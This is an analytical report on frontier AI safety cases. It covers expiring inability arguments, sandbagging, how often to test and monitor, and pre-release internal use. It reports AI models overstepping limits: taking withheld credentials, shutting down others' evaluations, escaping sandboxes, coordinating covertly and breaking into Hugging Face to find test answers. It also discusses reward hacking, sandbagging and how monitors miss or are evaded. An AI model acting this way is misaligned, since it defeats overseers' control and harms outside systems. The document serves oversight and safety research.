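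Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), researchers at Arcadia Impact and City St George's, University of London, tried to reuse this argument in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They imagined a company, RobotCorp, that wants a Gemini 2.5 agent to write code for its robots, which work alongside people. In its safety case, RobotCorp has to show that the chance of unacceptable harm over three months is below 1 in 10,000. Unacceptable harm includes any death or a loss of more than $10 million. Half of this allowance goes to harm from human malice, a quarter to mistakes by the agent, and a quarter, or 1 in 40,000, to scheming.

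The inability argument did not hold up well. Barrett and colleagues list 18 defeaters for the whole case, and 11 of them concern inability. An agent might do damage faster than people can respond, without stealth. It might try thousands of configurations until one works, without understanding its situation. The tests were narrow, and the comparison between the model and people was reversed on two of five tasks. The argument also assumed Google's internal oversight, which customers who buy the model do not get. Barrett and colleagues therefore suggest that the inability case was really a control case.

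They kept the argument as one of three supports for the claim about scheming, but they see "a strong case for removing the inability related branch" and plan to drop it. Most of their objections would have applied when Google DeepMind published its case, which suggests the argument was unsound from the start. Other objections depend partly on the agent becoming more capable. For example, new tools or a longer memory might give it the stealth that the tested model lacked.

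The study was a 12-week role-playing exercise by a team of four, who had no real controls to measure. One of the researchers had also led an earlier critical review of the Google DeepMind case. The study is therefore good evidence of gaps in the reasoning, but it doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 could have caused severe harm. Barrett and colleagues also expect inability arguments to stop working for the most capable models, citing the stealth and awareness that OpenAI's agents showed when they broke into Hugging Face.

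### How OpenAI lost its argument for Astra

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an observer can date fairly precisely when the company can no longer argue that a model is unable to cause harm. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 7 August, says that the company reached its "cannot rule out" finding on Astra the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments.

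According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also planned to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. On 18 August, OpenAI called the evidence preliminary. After more tests, it announced on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model it had placed at that level. OpenAI says a properly equipped Astra can find new security flaws by itself and turn them into working attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets.

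The inability argument for Astra failed on the night of 6 August, 26 days before OpenAI decided that the model had the ability. In between, the company could not show that Astra lacked the ability or that it was dangerous. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, so an inability argument fails once the developer cannot rule the ability out. If OpenAI had waited for proof of the ability, it would have relied for those weeks on a claim it could no longer support.

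The ability may also have appeared some time before it was found. A model can gain an ability at any point between two tests, so OpenAI's prompt response in August does not show how long the gap was.

Showing that a model falls below one capability threshold does not show that it is unable to cause harm. GPT-5.6 Sol was involved in the Hugging Face breach even though OpenAI had assessed it as below Critical. This does not contradict the assessment, because breaking into one company is less demanding than defeating many well-protected systems, and another model also played a key role. But "below Critical" did not mean that the model was unable to carry out a serious attack.

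When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, it could no longer argue that the model was unable to cause harm, so it relied on safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that it had significantly strengthened the protections against harmful cyber actions. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) mentions stricter isolation and encryption of checkpoints among the new measures. Later that month, OpenAI (2026) amended Astra's system card to cover "dots", always-on agents built on the same model. An agent that runs continuously has more time and opportunities to act than a chat assistant, so even if OpenAI had still been able to argue inability at release, it would have had to reassess that argument for dots.

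### Models that recognise a test

All of these tests work only if a model that can do a task does it when asked. They fail if the model recognises the test and deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues treat sandbagging as an open problem for every inability argument in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024). Goemans and colleagues (2024) thought that models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of it, and that it mattered less for safety cases concerned only with misuse by people.

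An argument that a model is unable to cause harm can stop holding if newer models can sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests. Suppose a developer's older models could not recognise a test, so their low scores were good evidence of inability. If a newer model can recognise one, a low score could mean either that it lacks the capability or that it is hiding it. The developer may still be able to tell which is true. Balesni and colleagues suggest showing that the model is incapable of sandbagging, monitoring its reasoning for signs of sandbagging, or training it in ways that make sandbagging hard.

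Each option becomes harder to use as models improve. Monitoring works best when a model can plan such behaviour only in text that people or another AI system can read. If the model could plan entirely in its internal activity, Balesni and colleagues believe that no current method could show that the monitoring was reliable. The inability argument would then be untestable, because neither a low score nor a clean record of reasoning would count as evidence. The argument can also become circular if a developer uses a model's inability to sandbag to support the test meant to establish that inability.

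Training can help by giving the model examples of good performance on similar tasks. A model that has learned to do well on those tasks should have difficulty failing at new ones of the same kind. But the examples have to be at least as good as the model's own best work, and they have to suit its strengths. If the examples use equations to solve physics problems and the model is better at running simulations, the training may hide part of its ability. People will find it harder to supply good enough examples once models outperform them.

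Balesni and colleagues also propose testing a series of models at regular steps in general capability. If scores on a dangerous task have risen with each model and then suddenly drop or level off, the developer has reason to investigate. When a new design produces a large jump, the developer should test extra versions, trained with less computing power, to fill the gap. This method would be most useful when progress is fast, but that is also when it requires the most extra work and the developer has the least time for it.

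### Expiry conditions and forecasts

A developer can state in advance when an inability argument will stop being valid. *Safety cases for frontier AI* gives an example with two buffers. One covers a year of expected gains from better scaffolding and prompts, and the other covers additional training, measured as a share of the computing power used for pre-training. Once the gains exceed these buffers, the developer must prepare a new case.

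How well this works depends on the unit the condition uses, as with retesting rules. A condition based on gains ends the case sooner when progress speeds up, provided someone measures the gains, while a fixed term such as one year does not adjust. A limit on additional training is easier to check but, like a compute threshold, misses gains in efficiency.

Barrett and colleagues tie RobotCorp's case to a particular model version, scaffold and set of permissions. If any of these changes, the agent can still propose code but cannot merge it until the company has repeated its checks. RobotCorp thus keeps the claim up to date during the three-month limit, so nobody has to assume that the agent stays the same. This is stricter than a calendar rule, and checks automatically become due more often when updates are more frequent.

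Frequent updates could also make the rule unworkable. If a new version came out every two weeks and the checks took two weeks, the agent would never regain permission to merge. RobotCorp would have to skip some versions or shorten the checks, and commercial pressure would push it towards shorter checks. The rule also applies only to changes in RobotCorp's own system. If an outsider discovers a new way to manipulate the unchanged agent, the rule does not require a new check.

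Clymer and colleagues write that an inability argument includes the claim that the system will remain unable to cause harm throughout the deployment window, even as it learns or people modify it. Developers could support this forecast by extrapolating from the relationship between training compute and capability, or by testing the model on easier versions of the dangerous task to see how far it is from being able to do the real one.

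Explicit forecasts are useful because they can be proved wrong before a model reaches the threshold. In the earlier example, a developer's model scores 40 against a threshold of 60, and the developer forecasts growth of 4 points a month. If its best model scores 50 a month later, the forecast is wrong and the developer should reopen the case, even though the score is still 10 points below the threshold and would have looked like a pass without a forecast.

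Capability forecasts have a poor recent record, as AISI's cyber predictions for 2026 showed. Extrapolation from training compute is also least reliable when AI contributes most to development, because a better algorithm or tool can raise capability without more compute. A developer can allow for this with a pessimistic forecast, but the more pessimistic the forecast, the sooner the developer can no longer argue that the model is unable to cause harm.

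### Safety cases that change with the system

A dynamic safety case is one that the developer keeps revising while the system is in use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* describes this as best practice in other industries, where developers treat a case as a "living document". Developers track measurements that support the case's claims, such as how often a model refuses harmful requests, and update the case at regular intervals or after events such as a new jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues also propose that auditors monitor systems continuously and revoke a system's certification if new evidence undermines its safety case.

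Revising the conclusion when the evidence changes is the most direct way to deal with expiry. It doesn't fix an argument that relied on the wrong tests, though continued use may reveal the mistake. It also works only if the developer can act on bad news. A company can withdraw a model from its own servers but can't recall weights it has published, so a case for an open-weight model has to allow for future gains in capability from the beginning.

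Constant revision can also make it harder for decision-makers to understand the safety case they approve. Barrett and colleagues warn that faster development leaves less time for scrutiny, and that AI-written documents can look coherent even if nobody has understood them. A company's staff could then update its safety case every week while no decision-maker could defend it. Barrett and colleagues propose that decision-makers demonstrate their understanding, for example by predicting what would happen if a control were unreliable, or by finding an error that an expert has planted in the case. They designed such tests for RobotCorp but did not try them out.

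### Replacing inability with safeguards

Once a model has a dangerous ability, the developer needs a control argument, which claims that safeguards will prevent the harm. This argument also includes an inability claim. According to Clymer and colleagues, the developer has to show that neither users nor the AI system can get around the safeguards. Testers have to look for the best available strategies for doing so and show that these fail. Balesni and colleagues add that the testers must be better at defeating the safeguards than the model is. Once the model overtakes them, they can no longer test the control argument either.

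The RobotCorp case shows how a developer can slow this decay. The inherited argument rested on the assumption that oversight designed for human staff would also work on an AI agent. Barrett and colleagues dropped this assumption and designed checks for an agent that writes code at least as well as the company's best reviewer. Every change must pass these checks, which use several tools with different blind spots and run on systems the agent cannot alter. Another check covers the agent's whole history of contributions, in case it has spread an attack over many harmless-looking changes. This removed four defeaters, which had all depended on the agent outsmarting a human reviewer.

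Some of the new claims still depend on limits to the agent's abilities, especially the claim that it cannot alter the systems that check its work. Claims based on the robots' physical limits depend much less on what the agent is unable to do. If hardware limits how hard an arm can push and software cannot change that limit, better coding skills do not help the agent exceed it. Few uses of AI have such a barrier, and a general-purpose assistant with internet access has nothing comparable.

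Several layers can make up for each other's weaknesses, but only if they fail independently. Suppose the agent makes one harmful attempt, and the code checks and physical protections each have a 1 in 200 chance of failing to stop it. If the failures are independent, the chance of harm is 1 in 40,000, which matches RobotCorp's allowance for scheming. If the same weakness defeats both layers, the chance is 1 in 200. A more capable agent could search for such a shared weakness, so RobotCorp would have to retest the layers together as well as separately.

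In a trustworthiness argument, by contrast, the developer claims that the model would behave well even if it were capable of causing harm. In 2024, Balesni and colleagues considered the science too immature for this to be more than a supporting argument. In 2026, Barrett and colleagues knew of no safety case based on alignment that a customer such as RobotCorp could use. Trustworthiness arguments can also stop being valid, because further training may change how a model behaves.

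Clymer and colleagues rated 16 example arguments, covering all four kinds, and gave none of them top marks for practicality, strength and scalability together. Control arguments may well last longer than inability arguments, since a model has to gain the dangerous ability and also get past the safeguards. But the situation is worse when a control argument fails, because the model may have had the ability for months. A model whose inability argument has just failed may be barely able to cause the harm, and the developer may still have time to add protections.

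## Evaluation at checkpoints and continuous monitoring

When a model has only just become able to cause harm, its developer may still have time to add protections if someone notices the change. How soon someone notices depends on how the developer tests and monitors its models. The four main designs differ in how deeply and how often they probe a model.

### Four designs

A test before release can be the most thorough, because experts have the finished model and can put the most work into elicitation. But the results arrive only after training ends, and models that the company uses only internally may never get such a test. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some evaluators therefore want outside testing to take place during training. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, told Axios that "external deployment is just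 no longer the important barrier for harm". *We need 3rd party training run assessments* adds that an intermediate checkpoint may reveal something about a model that the final one does not.

Tests at set intervals of compute or time, like those in the early company frameworks, can catch capability growth during a training run or in a released model that has gained better tools. They can be nearly as thorough as a test before release. But if a model crosses a threshold the day after a test, nobody finds out until the next one.

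Developers can run the same automated tests, which need little compute, on every checkpoint saved during training. They can then see a sudden rise in scores within days and tell roughly when it began. Pretraining loss needs no extra test because training already produces it. It measures how well a model compresses text after pretraining alone, and a lower loss is better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that this loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. A developer watching only the loss would miss whatever the model gained from reinforcement learning, the source of many recent improvements.

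Tracking what models do for staff and customers can reveal abilities that nobody thought to test, as well as gains from tools that users build themselves. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Such figures are useful because benchmarks may not reflect how much work AI automates in practice, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*.

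Success rates in real use also depend on what people ask for. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. In an equal mix of the two, the average would be 52%. If monitoring grew to three-quarters of the mix, the average would rise to about 66% without any change in the model. Ordinary research also contains few requests for anything dangerous, so it provides little evidence about whether a model could help with a biological weapon.

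People may also be slow to use what a model can do. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study of Claude Code. The longest stretches of work without human intervention nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. They lengthened steadily instead of jumping whenever a new model came out, which suggests that product improvements and users' growing trust were partly responsible. Anthropic calls the gap between what models could handle and what people let them do a "deployment overhang". A jump in capability may therefore take months to show up in usage data.

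Privacy limits this design as well. In November 2026, Anthropic began offering some business customers a system that looks for misuse across many requests. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that the customer's own security team reads the flagged conversations, while Anthropic receives only data about the monitoring. This arrangement may catch an attack, but it gives Anthropic little evidence of what its models can do.

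### How long detection takes

Let I be the interval between tests and R the time it takes to run a test and read the results. If a model crosses a threshold at a random moment, the next test is on average half an interval away. The average detection delay is therefore

I/2 + R

and the longest is I + R. The time the developer needs to respond comes on top of this.

The table compares a six-month cycle with a weekly one. The last column shows how much a capability that doubles every four months would grow during the average delay.

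| Interval | Time to run and read the test | Average delay | Longest delay | Growth during the average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | Two weeks | 15 weeks | 28 weeks | 82% |
| One week | One day | 4.5 days | 8 days | 3% |
| One week | Two weeks | 17.5 days | 3 weeks | 10% |

With the six-month cycle, the model is typically well past the threshold by the time anyone knows. Testing more often helps only up to a point, as the last row shows, because R accounts for most of the delay once the interval is short. A developer that started a two-week test every week would also always have at least two running at once. Some assessments take far longer than two weeks. METR's assessment of Anthropic drew on about 11 weeks of data, according to NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). This indicates how long a deep study can take even with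 good access, although the assessment was not a test for one dangerous ability.

These figures assume that the test always detects the ability. Suppose instead that a cheap weekly test has only a probability q of catching a model that is over the threshold. If each week's result is independent of the last, the average delay becomes

I × (1/q − 1/2) + R

With q at 20%, the delay is about 32 days, still less than a third of the delay in the six-month cycle. So a weak test can lead to a shorter delay than a strong one if the developer runs it often enough.

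Misses are usually not independent, because a badly designed test that misses an ability this week will miss it again next week for the same reason.

Capability often jumps when a training run ends or a new tool arrives, so a model usually doesn't cross a threshold at a random moment. If a developer tests after each of these events, the delay can be much shorter than the formula suggests. It could be longer if the developer schedules tests around product launches.

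### Watching what a model can do and what it does

All of these delays concern capability, but much of what companies call monitoring concerns behaviour. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* distinguishes capability tests, which measure what a model could accomplish or enable someone else to accomplish, from studies of misalignment, which examine whether the model behaves as its developers and users intended. A behaviour monitor would find nothing to flag in a model that could break into a bank but never tries, yet it would raise many alarms about a weak model that cheats constantly but may be unable to do much damage.

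Anthropic's most detailed public figures are about how its agents behave. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports on the oversight of agents separately from how much AI research AI performs and how the company allocates its computing power. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Software screened every action before an agent carried it out. It blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or over 21,000 in total.

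A second system examines records afterwards and flags one or two cases in every 1,000, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). The blog rud.is (2026), reviewing Anthropic's August risk report, describes a further stage that filters out false positives. This leaves about 50 agent runs a week for researchers to read.

The figures show that Anthropic can stop an agent's action before it takes effect, and roughly how often it does so. They do not show how many harmful actions the software let through or how many blocked actions were harmless. Infobae reports that Anthropic considers misconduct by individual agents rare, but expects the consequences of a single decision to grow as more work is automated.

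These figures show very little about capability. If a new model can break into systems its predecessor could not, but is no more likely to try, the block rate stays at one in 47,000 even though the model is far more dangerous. A block also ends the attempt before anyone can see whether it would have worked. The billion decisions are evidence that staff find the agents useful, but a company can reach that number by running more agents as well as by building better ones.

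Individual cases can be more informative than the rates. If a reviewer reads that an agent found a previously unknown flaw in the company's software, the developer has learned something about the model's hacking ability and should rerun the relevant capability test. This depends on the case reaching a reviewer, and coverage of the later checks varied widely in the August report. One monitor covered every response in which a model reasoned at length inside a common agent scaffold. Another covered a quarter of the consequential actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic with tool use, and about 0.02% of the rest.

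At a 0.2% sampling rate, an event would have to happen about 350 times to have an even chance of appearing in the sample at least once. Sampling at this rate can detect repeated behavior but will almost certainly miss a single event. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended this kind of monitoring to most other internal use of agents built on its frontier models.

Continuous monitoring can also detect problems late if nobody reviews its records. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search of old records after Anthropic learned that models had reached the open internet during tests. The first pass selected 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. One incident from January was discovered only in August, about seven months later. That delay is as long as the worst case under six-monthly testing.

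A monitor can also fail silently. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for blocking help with chemical and biological weapons did not run on conversations in which contractors gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had this access and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging. A monitor that is off produces the same empty report as one that has found nothing, so a developer has to feed in known bad cases from time to time and check that the monitor flags them.

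### Testing during training at Anthropic

Anthropic has given an unusually full account of how it monitors models during training, though again mostly for behaviour. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the effort began with Claude Sonnet 3.7. The company discovered only late in training that this model tended to reward-hack, or earn the reward for a task without doing the task. Anthropic's tools have since grown from a handful of classifiers to automated review of all training environments, before and during a run.

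In February 2026, Anthropic staff noticed that Mythos Preview, then in reinforcement learning, had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before these habits appeared, and changed the environments that had produced them. If the company had checked only at the end of the run, it would have had to discard much more work or train the habits out. Problems found early take less work to fix, which matters when a launch date is near.

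The same would apply to a capability such as hacking. If an automated test shows that a checkpoint has suddenly become good at it, the developer can halt the run, tighten security, and decide whether to continue. If the developer tests only at the end of the run, it will have spent weeks training and storing a dangerous model under protections chosen for a weaker one.

By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and a person had to decide on each one that was flagged. In April it froze all changes for about a month and rebuilt the process. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. The checks had become inadequate as development sped up, much as a static safeguard does.

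### What frequent testing costs

Cheap tests are weaker than expert ones, and some expert tests are hard to make cheap. One evaluator told Axios that to find out whether a model can exploit serious unpublished software flaws, his team would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. If every test needed one new flaw, two tests a year would cost $100,000 to $200,000, and weekly tests would cost $2.6 million to $5.2 million. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) finds that outside evaluators also often get limited access to models, limited information and little time, which can make their tests less rigorous. Weekly in-depth tests by outsiders would need a standing arrangement, such as evaluators embedded in the company.

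More frequent testing produces more false alarms. Suppose a developer checks 20 abilities, and each check has a 1% chance of raising an alarm when nothing is wrong. Testing twice a year means 40 checks and a false alarm about every two and a half years. Weekly testing means 1,040 checks and about ten false alarms a year. If each one triggers a two-week expert assessment, the experts spend about 20 weeks a year on false alarms. The developer could act only when the same alarm occurs two weeks in a row, which would cut false alarms to about one every ten years if the errors were independent. This would delay the response to a real alarm by a week, and it would not help when the test is faulty.

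Small changes are also hard to detect. A capability that doubles every four months grows by about 4% in a week, whereas METR's upper estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was more than five times its central estimate. Comparing checkpoints on identical tasks removes some of that uncertainty, because much of it comes from the choice of tasks. Even so, weekly scores are more useful for detecting a jump, or a trend over a couple of months, than for measuring one week's growth.

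Frequent tests can affect training, because test questions may end up in the training data and staff who see the scores every week may start to base decisions on them. Suppose that 25 checkpoints are equally capable and that the test has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. A developer that picks the checkpoint with the lowest score on a dangerous ability will, on average, record a score about 6 points too low. The problem is worse if a monitor's output affects the reward, because the model may then learn to evade the monitor instead of avoiding the behaviour. Anthropic modified the classifier it uses in training environments to avoid encouraging this. A developer can protect its expert tests by keeping the tasks private and never using the results to choose between training methods.

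Human review is the hardest part to scale. Inc. Russia reports that Anthropic's agents worked more total hours than its staff for the first time in March 2026, and six times as many by August. Even a non-technical employee would need half the working day to read everything their agents produce. If flagged cases grow in proportion to agents' work while the number of reviewers stays the same, each reviewer must spend less time on each case or leave more cases unread.

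Reviewers also get used to false alarms. If only one flag in 50 is real, someone who dismisses all of them will be right 98% of the time. Anthropic found that its reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training longer than necessary. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

### Frequent screening with deep tests on a trigger

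Several proposals combine the designs by using tests that need few resources to determine when to run more intensive ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests that better automated evaluations and training metrics could identify concerning models before a company commits resources to a full assessment. A template policy from METR starts with less intensive evaluations and requires a developer to test during development and both before and after deployment.

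The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI takes a similar approach. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) calls evaluations "integral along the entire model lifecycle" and commits signatories to continuously assessing whether their safeguards work. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin summarises the process as lighter tests at suitable trigger points, a full assessment before the model goes on the market, and monitoring afterwards. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers must define their risk tiers in advance, so they cannot quietly raise the level of risk they accept when a release is due.

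The gain in speed can be large. Suppose a weekly automated test takes a day and triggers a two-week expert test when it raises an alarm. The average delay is then 4.5 + 14 = 18.5 days, against 105 days for the six-month cycle. If the weekly test never detects one crossing in five, and the developer keeps its six-monthly expert tests to catch those, the average rises to about 36 days. Without the six-monthly tests, the missed crossings might never be found.

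The alarm should go off before the model reaches the threshold. This scheme can take up to 22 days to find and confirm a crossing. If new protections take another six weeks, the developer needs 64 days of warning, during which a capability that doubles every four months grows by a factor of 1.44. The alarm therefore has to be set at about 70% of the threshold, or about 35% if the cheap test might also understate the model's capability by half. A lower alarm level reduces the risk of a late warning, but the developer pays for more expert tests on models that are still safe. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds follow the same logic.

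A trigger can lead to a pause instead of a deeper test. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each laboratory would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss to set limits. Reinforcement learning leaves the pretraining loss unchanged, so a laboratory could stop just short of a limit and still make its model more capable. The other measurements would therefore have to cover post-training.

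## Models used inside the laboratory before release

A developer can start using a model weeks or months before running the final release tests. During that time, the model may write training code and run experiments for its successors, with access to internal systems and without the protections planned for the customer release.

### Claude Mythos Preview, February to April 2026

Anthropic has published enough dates to trace this gap for Claude Mythos Preview. Its staff could previously use a new model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. The early signs for Mythos Preview were so strong that, for the first time, Anthropic kept a model out of its internal coding tools for another 24 hours of checks. The model's system card describes about a dozen quick assessments by specialists in alignment, interpretability and security. The specialists replayed a week of real requests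 from the company's coding agents, looked for sandbagging, and tried to get the model to steal its own weights, which it refused to do.

The team found no evidence of coherent harmful goals, and Anthropic opened the model to widespread internal use on 24 February. By March, research staff were estimating in the Slack poll how much more productive it made them. Anthropic published the system card on 7 April, according to *Overview*, a wiki about the document, and released the model only to a small number of partners. By then, staff had been using it for six weeks. Most results in the card describe the final version of the model rather than the version staff first used.

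Six weeks of help from Mythos Preview probably did not bring the next model much closer. Redwood Research's guess implies that the model made overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. That would add about eight days of progress in six weeks, and older models would have provided part of that gain. The more immediate problem was what the model might do with its access.

Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use. Early versions of the model obtained credentials that staff had deliberately withheld, and one published internal material against a user's wishes. When a researcher wanted to end one evaluation, another version shut down colleagues' evaluations as well. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was taking reckless shortcuts to finish its tasks and had no hidden goal, and it thinks the risk was manageable. But it says it did not know how much risk these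 versions posed when it first let staff use them.

The 24-hour review missed the worst behaviour. Its automated tests could not easily imitate long sessions on networked computers, and a small group of testers could not reproduce the variety of real work. Mythos Preview also appeared safer than Claude Opus 4.6 in tests of its inclinations, so a developer that looked only at inclinations would have expected the risk to fall. Anthropic attributes the added risk to the model's greater capability and the new uses this allowed. The company adjusted the model's training and added targeted tests. It plans to repeat the review for future models and to rehearse it on earlier versions.

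### Insider access

Research agents need access to code and computers to be useful. Sarma and colleagues, in an October 2026 paper for the research organisation RAND, describe this as an existing security problem, because the agents have insider-level access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models. Anyone who compromised such an agent could subtly influence the development of future AI systems.

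The risk can also grow without an attacker. Suppose a company checks an agent in January and allows it to edit training code. In April the company switches the agent to a stronger model and leaves its permissions unchanged. The agent can now do more with the same access, and the permission has become a static safeguard, based on what the January model could do.

In early April, Anthropic's security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and Anthropic was using autonomous agents on a scale that its access controls and monitoring were not designed for. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most work on new product features. It gave fewer accounts standing access to weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing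 traffic by default. Most teams had met their targets by early summer, but the company had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's existing safeguards for internal use suited earlier models, which stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction. Many of the controls checked only one action at a time. In 2026 the company gave some staff access to a model that had disproved a conjecture in geometry and was designed to work alone for very long periods. This model often kept trying when it met a restriction.

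In one internal test, it worked on the contest to train a small language model quickly and found a better schedule for the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each training step. OpenAI had told it to share its results only on the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions called for a public submission. After an hour, the model found a way around the restrictions on its environment and submitted the method publicly. Earlier models had failed to find a way out and had given up on the submission. Several later records cite the method, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, so an unreleased model had already contributed to other people's work on AI training.

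After this and other incidents, OpenAI paused access. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that tracks whole sessions and can pause them. When it replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access. By 20 July it had seen no serious circumvention in several weeks.

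This is also evidence for limited internal use before release. Staff found these failures early because few people had access and the company was monitoring the model.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the July breach to a research model that the company never intended to release, so a release evaluation would not have covered it. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of this model and GPT-5.6 Sol, and had switched off the usual safeguards because they would have hidden what the models could do.

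OpenAI assumed that its isolated environment would contain the agents and that each would work alone. OpenAI says in its technical report that it had balanced security against usefulness, based on its understanding of the threat at the time. The agents found previously unknown flaws in a service that supplied them with software, used the service to communicate, and reached the internet. Some then broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to their test. METR (2026), which investigated with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated and 700 had joined the attack.

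OpenAI had noticed parts of this behaviour well before the breach, which took place from 11 to 13 July.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission | The significance did not become clear to the leaders who later handled the July response |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to agents that were using the software service to communicate and to reach other systems | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
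| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator control of the service, which had crashed the day before | Took it offline, revoked credentials and blocked known routes, then resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security alert flagged unusual activity involving the service's credentials | Stopped the test and, the next day, linked the activity to Hugging Face |

The first warning came more than six weeks before the breach. Staff had already seen the dangerous behaviour, so more frequent capability tests would not have solved this problem. The company needed clearer rules on who should be told about such behaviour and who could stop a run.

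OpenAI also had monitors that read models' reasoning. It used them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In a separate test after the incident, ChatGPT's standard instructions and software cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Both results benefit from hindsight, but they suggest the company's research network had weaker protection from these models than customers would have had.

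By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work with the research model's family and locked its weights. They found another checkpoint still in use and shut it down on 29 July. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned frontier training run was still on hold in late August. The breach and the evidence about Astra's hacking ability were both reasons for this slowdown.

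OpenAI let work resume only under stricter isolation and wider monitoring. It expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the model use it covers. The company also warns in its technical report that a security guarantee may not last, because production systems change quickly.

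### Evaluations with the internet left on

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to examine its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but someone had mistakenly left it on in an outside evaluator's environment. Anthropic admits it had largely relied on that environment's configuration as its only layer of defence. It had also generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation records, after the tests were over.

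*Addressing Recent Incidents*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, explains how such a mistake can occur. Irregular's engineers invented a company name for a simulated target without realising that it matched a real domain, and the test environment had internet access. In the vast majority of runs the models stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful they tried to get into the real domain.

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its internal ones. It also stopped higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, and some were still waiting for manual review at the end of August. Its internal evaluations now run with software that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asks outside testers to check the isolation before every evaluation, state which targets are off limits, and confirm that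 the task can be solved. Confirming that tasks can be solved also addresses a weakness in OpenAI's tests. Of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the Hugging Face breach, 93% came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

A correctly configured test can still go wrong. The UK's AISI deliberately gave models internet access for a cyber evaluation, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during it. AISI attributes the incident partly to its own evaluation design and urges caution in interpreting it. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI's models were also involved in incidents at AISI and at Irregular, the latter on 29 July, eight days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI said it would review its procedures for outside tests, including when to allow internet access and when to stop a test.

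### Incidents after the August changes

In September, an agent in an OpenAI training run reached the internet from an environment the company had intended to isolate. Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors* reports that OpenAI paused frontier reinforcement learning while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI had announced stricter network isolation a month earlier, so the new controls either did not cover this environment or failed.

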